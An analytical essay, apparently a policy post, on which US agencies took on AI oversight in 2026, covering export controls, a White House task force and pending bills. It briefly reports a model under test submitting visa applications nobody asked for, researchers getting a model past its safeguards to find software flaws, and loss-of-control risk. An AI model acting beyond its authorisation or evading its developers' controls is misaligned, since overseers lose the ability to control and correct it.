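The predictions below are based on the work each agency was doing before 2026. "Received" means that the president assigned the task, which is weak evidence of whether the agency wanted it.

| Agency | Part of the task that suits it | What Wilson's rules predict | What happened in 2026 |
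|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Military use of AI, cyber operations | Seek military uses, fight outside limits on them, avoid regulating civilian firms | Fought a supplier's limits on military use |
| NSA | Measuring how well models hack | Seek sole control | Received the final say on which models are dangerous enough to need special handling |
| Energy Department | Nuclear weapons knowledge, large computers | Seek nuclear tests, avoid general testing | Unclear |
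| CISA | Defence of civilian networks and infrastructure | Seek this work, avoid judging models | Received both |
| Director of National Intelligence | Foreign threats | Seek foreign intelligence work, avoid domestic policy | Accepted the lead on domestic AI policy |

The best evidence concerns the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the Pentagon.

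The department gave up some of the most capable models on the market to stay free to use AI as it chose, a trade Wilson would expect. But it could buy from Anthropic's competitors, so it may not have lost much, and it gave up a tool rather than money or staff. As a supplier, Anthropic also had no authority over the department, so it was not an overseer in Wilson's sense. Personal hostility may have played a part too. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's senior research official, publicly called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a liar with "a god-complex".

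Most of the other entries come from the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. The order, as published in the Federal Register, makes all the work subject to the availability of appropriations, so it promises no new money. Agencies therefore had little reason to seek these tasks as a way to grow, and those that wanted to be left alone could not easily refuse the president.

The NSA's role comes closest to testing Wilson's claim. Because its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", the agency gained nearly sole control of work close to its core mission, but no extra funds. An executive of the kind Wilson describes would seek that task, while one trying to maximise the agency's budget would not. If the NSA lobbied for that wording, that would be good evidence for Wilson's claim, but the order doesn't show who asked for it.

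CISA had 30 days to issue directives on defending civilian agencies' systems and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. This was its usual work, but helping to design the tests for models was less familiar. CISA had already lost a third of its staff, so if it does little about either task, outsiders will have trouble telling whether it was reluctant or had too few staff.

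The order's failure to name the Energy Department is not evidence that Energy refused anything, since the order deals with hacking and Energy's expertise is in nuclear weapons. Energy's experts also belong to the group of security agencies that Commerce's centre leads.

The Treasury is the most surprising recipient. The order directed it to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which to patch first, and to design the model reviews with the NSA and CISA. Banks are an obvious target for hackers, but finding software flaws is very different from collecting taxes and managing the national debt. Wilson would expect a treasury secretary to resist work that was unfamiliar to his department and shared with other agencies, but Scott Bessent encouraged more oversight of AI. Niskanen's theory doesn't explain this either, since the work brought no money.

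### The shutdown of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after their release, two of Anthropic's models went offline worldwide under the Commerce Department's power over exports. The executive order of ten days earlier could not have supplied that authority, because its section on model reviews does not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model. But that limit applied only to the section and did not affect the departments' existing legal powers.

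A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter did not order Anthropic to switch off either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everybody because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

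The letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An existing regulation lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when a product may reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

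Both grounds were shaky. The bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving customers remote access to software, without transferring the technology or source code, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the bureau lacked that power. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners everywhere. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

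The alarm had started at Amazon, whose researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. According to Rasser, Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to Bessent. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the technique unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. Anthropic disputes this, reporting that several weaker models found the same flaws and that researchers at Commerce's testing centre considered Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong, both before and after the company improved them. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but if it describes the testers' view correctly, the department's experts were less worried than its secretary.

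On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on future releases. Four days later he withdrew the remaining controls, citing the bureau's new risk evaluation, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable returned to the public on 1 July after 18 days offline.

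Wilson and Niskanen would both expect the export bureau to want this new power, because licensing is its normal work and no other agency would share the power. So the letter can't show whether the department cared more about autonomy or size. But the letter fits badly with Wilson's advice to avoid tasks that turn an agency's constituency hostile. Commerce looks to business for support, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. His bureau's own advice about remote access gave Lutnick a good excuse for doing nothing. He went ahead anyway, perhaps because he wanted the power or because people close to the president wanted the models stopped.

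The episode also shows how sharing a task among agencies can affect people outside government who depend on their decision. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable before its release and approved it. The company had been dealing with two White House offices, the Treasury, Commerce and several national security agencies, and approval from some of them evidently did not bind the rest.

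### The White House task force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The vice chairs are Michael from the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members. Neither Clayton nor any of the vice chairs runs Commerce's model reviews, CISA or Energy's laboratories.

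The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends in mid-February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the members asked the president's outside science advisers to assess three kinds of risk: cyberattacks and critical infrastructure; biological threats and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability".

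Clayton's appointment looks like a clear departure from Wilson's rules. The intelligence director now leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). American intelligence agencies are wary of domestic work because the congressional inquiries of the 1970s exposed how they had spied on citizens. Wilson would call this a learned vulnerability and expect a director to avoid such work.

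But the appointment suits Clayton's job better than it seems. An intelligence director spends much of his time coordinating agencies that belong to other departments, and Curi reports that officials expected Clayton to do the same for AI. He had also chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, so he knew how to regulate companies. The president seems to have chosen Clayton himself more than his agency, and an official who refuses such a request is unlikely to stay in favour.

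He had to reconcile Bessent and Wiles, who favoured some oversight, with David Sacks and Michael, who feared that new rules would slow companies down. Commerce and the White House science office under Michael Kratsios were also in a more ordinary contest for turf. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) described the two offices competing for influence at an international summit in September that they were supposed to run together. A White House spokesperson called the story "fake news". One source dismissed the science office as a shop of "thinkers", because Commerce had the legal powers.

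Kupor suggested in October that the task force might divide AI regulation among agencies, though he thought it was too early to know. Wilson's account gives this idea some support, because agencies are likely to do a task better when it resembles what their staff already do. The Energy Department, for example, could test models for nuclear knowledge without having to judge whether a chatbot is safe for hospitals. But some risks don't resemble any agency's existing work.

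### A risk that fits no core mission

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The task force faced a milder, related problem almost at once. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force also told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

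No agency has an obvious claim to such a case. Intelligence agencies look for a foreign government behind an intrusion, and here there was none. CISA could help a victim repair its systems, but its expertise is in networks rather than model behavior. The June order tells prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers, and computer-crime law generally depends on what a person knew or intended. When a model does something nobody asked for, a prosecutor may not have a suspect. The NSA's tests under the order measure skill at hacking, which doesn't determine how easy a model is to control.

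Each agency will tend to see only the consequences that reach it. The State Department sees strange visa applications and a bank sees an intruder, though both might have the same cause. Staff at Commerce's centre are the most likely to notice the connection, because they study the models themselves. But this is the kind of task that makes executives cautious, because testers get no credit when they prevent a problem and will be blamed if they miss one.

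So far the government has left much of this work to the companies. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September, and the task force agreed dates with them on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

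The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That fairly describes one part of loss of control. But nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish, and a company can break its pledge without breaking a law. Kupor and other officials think securities law will discipline companies, since directors who hide a bad audit from investors could be liable. This might work well against misleading statements to shareholders, but it gives a company less reason to worry about harm to people who don't own its shares.

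### The agencies that the bills would put in charge

Members of Congress have mostly turned to Commerce. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a discussion draft that would establish the testing centre in law and have the commerce secretary appoint its director (Nextgov, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A separate bill from the House science committee would also keep the work at Commerce for now.

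| Proposal | Agency in charge | What the agency would do |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan discussion draft | Commerce's testing centre | Develop standards, study national security risks, oversee a system of independent audits |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce Department | Register independent evaluators and receive their warnings |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Run mandatory tests before companies release their models |

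Under the Obernolte–Trahan draft, large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor every six months and give it full access to their records, staff and systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model causing grave harm by acting on its own without meaningful human oversight, so the centre would handle at least part of the loss-of-control problem. It would also get $100 million a year, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, ten times what Congress gave it for 2026. The Energy Department would only share a testbed program with two science agencies, FedScoop noted.

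Politico published the draft that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would have 72 hours to tell Commerce about an imminent danger. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's bill, the FRONTIER Act. He thinks it might even make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The draft's threshold would at least be clearer than the one Lutnick applied in June.

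Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal are sponsoring the bill that would give the Department of Energy oversight of frontier AI. It would cover every developer above a certain level of computing power, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill would be a good test of Wilson's claim. Energy would gain formal powers and perhaps a large staff, but it would have to judge many dangers its laboratories know little about and police an industry that might otherwise be a friendly partner in computing. Wilson would expect Energy's leaders to ask for the nuclear part and resist the rest, while Niskanen would expect them to lobby for the whole program.

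### Why the work went where it did

The president's decisions explain most of the assignments. Trump chose Clayton, and his order gave the NSA, CISA and the Treasury their tasks. According to BGR, he had rejected an earlier draft of the order in May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after Sacks objected. Agency heads could not have planned for that. With the White House deciding so much itself, agencies have little room to show what they want, which makes 2026 a poor year for testing Wilson's claim.

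Existing statutes matter less than they appear to. They do explain why the government used export controls in June, since Commerce had a law it could use and the testing centre had none. But the law fitted badly, and Lutnick stretched it. Officials also don't depend much on which department holds the legal power when they can get what they want by asking. On 26 June another developer limited the first release of its new model to a small group of partners at the government's request, with no licence requirement.

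Expertise did not decide which agencies got the work. If it had, the Treasury would not have received the clearinghouse for software flaws ahead of the NSA or CISA. The usual complaint is a shortage of experts, and Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government must rebuild its expertise at once. The shortage may limit how well the agencies do their work, and it could explain a poor performance by CISA.

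The views of individual appointees explain the Treasury's role better than Wilson's claim does. Bessent favours some oversight, and his department has taken on a task far from its mission. Michael, who represents the Pentagon on the task force, is wary of regulation, but Wilson would also expect the Pentagon to avoid regulating civilian companies, so its behaviour fits both explanations. A change of treasury secretary might help distinguish them. If the next secretary lets the clearinghouse decline, Bessent's views probably mattered most, but if the department keeps defending it, the work will have become part of what the department considers its job.

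### Whether a new agency would do better

davekasten draws a practical lesson from Wilson. He used to think that a government facing a new threat should use the agencies it already had, because that was faster. If those agencies will fight the task even when they can have unlimited money for it, he now thinks it may be better to set up new ones that want the job. His models are the wartime OSS and its British counterpart, the Special Operations Executive, which were energetic and made plenty of mistakes. He also suspects that Congress would resist creating them, and admits that he has no solution to this.

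The argument davekasten makes for a new agency depends on existing agencies being unwilling to take on the work, and there is little evidence of that for AI. Commerce and the White House science office have been competing for influence, and the Treasury took on work that it could have avoided. Ting's model of how legislatures assign tasks predicts that Congress will give a new task to an existing agency when that agency wants to do less than Congress does, but that is exactly when davekasten would want a new agency.

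Rasser makes a stronger case, which does not depend on anyone being unwilling. He wants Congress to create an agency to review the security of AI models, and to give it its own emergency powers and protection against capture by industry. Critics will object that companies or politicians would control it. He replies that they already have too much influence, since one company's unconfirmed claims about a competitor's product set off the shutdown in June. An agency with published procedures would at least have had to check the claims and consider a milder remedy.

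However, Commerce's centre also began as a new unit whose leaders seem to have wanted the work, and their enthusiasm did not protect it from the upheavals of 2025 and 2026, because it had no statute and little money. Much of what a new agency would gain from Congress is therefore legal protection and a budget, which Congress could also give the existing centre.

A new agency would also start without enough people. It would have to recruit from the small group of experts that the NSA, Energy's laboratories and the centre already compete for, and then wait for their security clearances. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal for mandatory tests under which a developer could release its model anyway if the testers missed their deadline. The requirement would therefore be only as strong as the testers' capacity, and an understaffed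 new agency would miss many deadlines.

The older agencies would not welcome it either. The NSA will not readily hand over its classified tests, and Commerce is unlikely to give up its export powers to a rival. Sacks told the G20 ministers in September that he opposed a new regulator because plenty of laws already applied to AI. The administration was still debating a compromise modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers. Policy Soup's *H.R. 9925 (119th)* (2026) shows that a bill on federal oversight of frontier AI went to two House committees the day it was introduced in July. Both committees would have a say over whichever agency got the work.

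The delay and expense of a new agency seem hard to justify for hacking and nuclear weapons, because the people who understand those dangers already work for the government and mostly want to stay where they are useful. A new agency is easier to justify for loss of control of AI, because no existing agency regards preventing it as its main job. Congress could begin with a separate unit inside Commerce's centre, with its own budget and a legal duty to investigate incidents, and make it independent later if the department neglected it. That would be quicker than founding an agency, though the unit would still answer to a commerce secretary who also wants American companies to sell their models.
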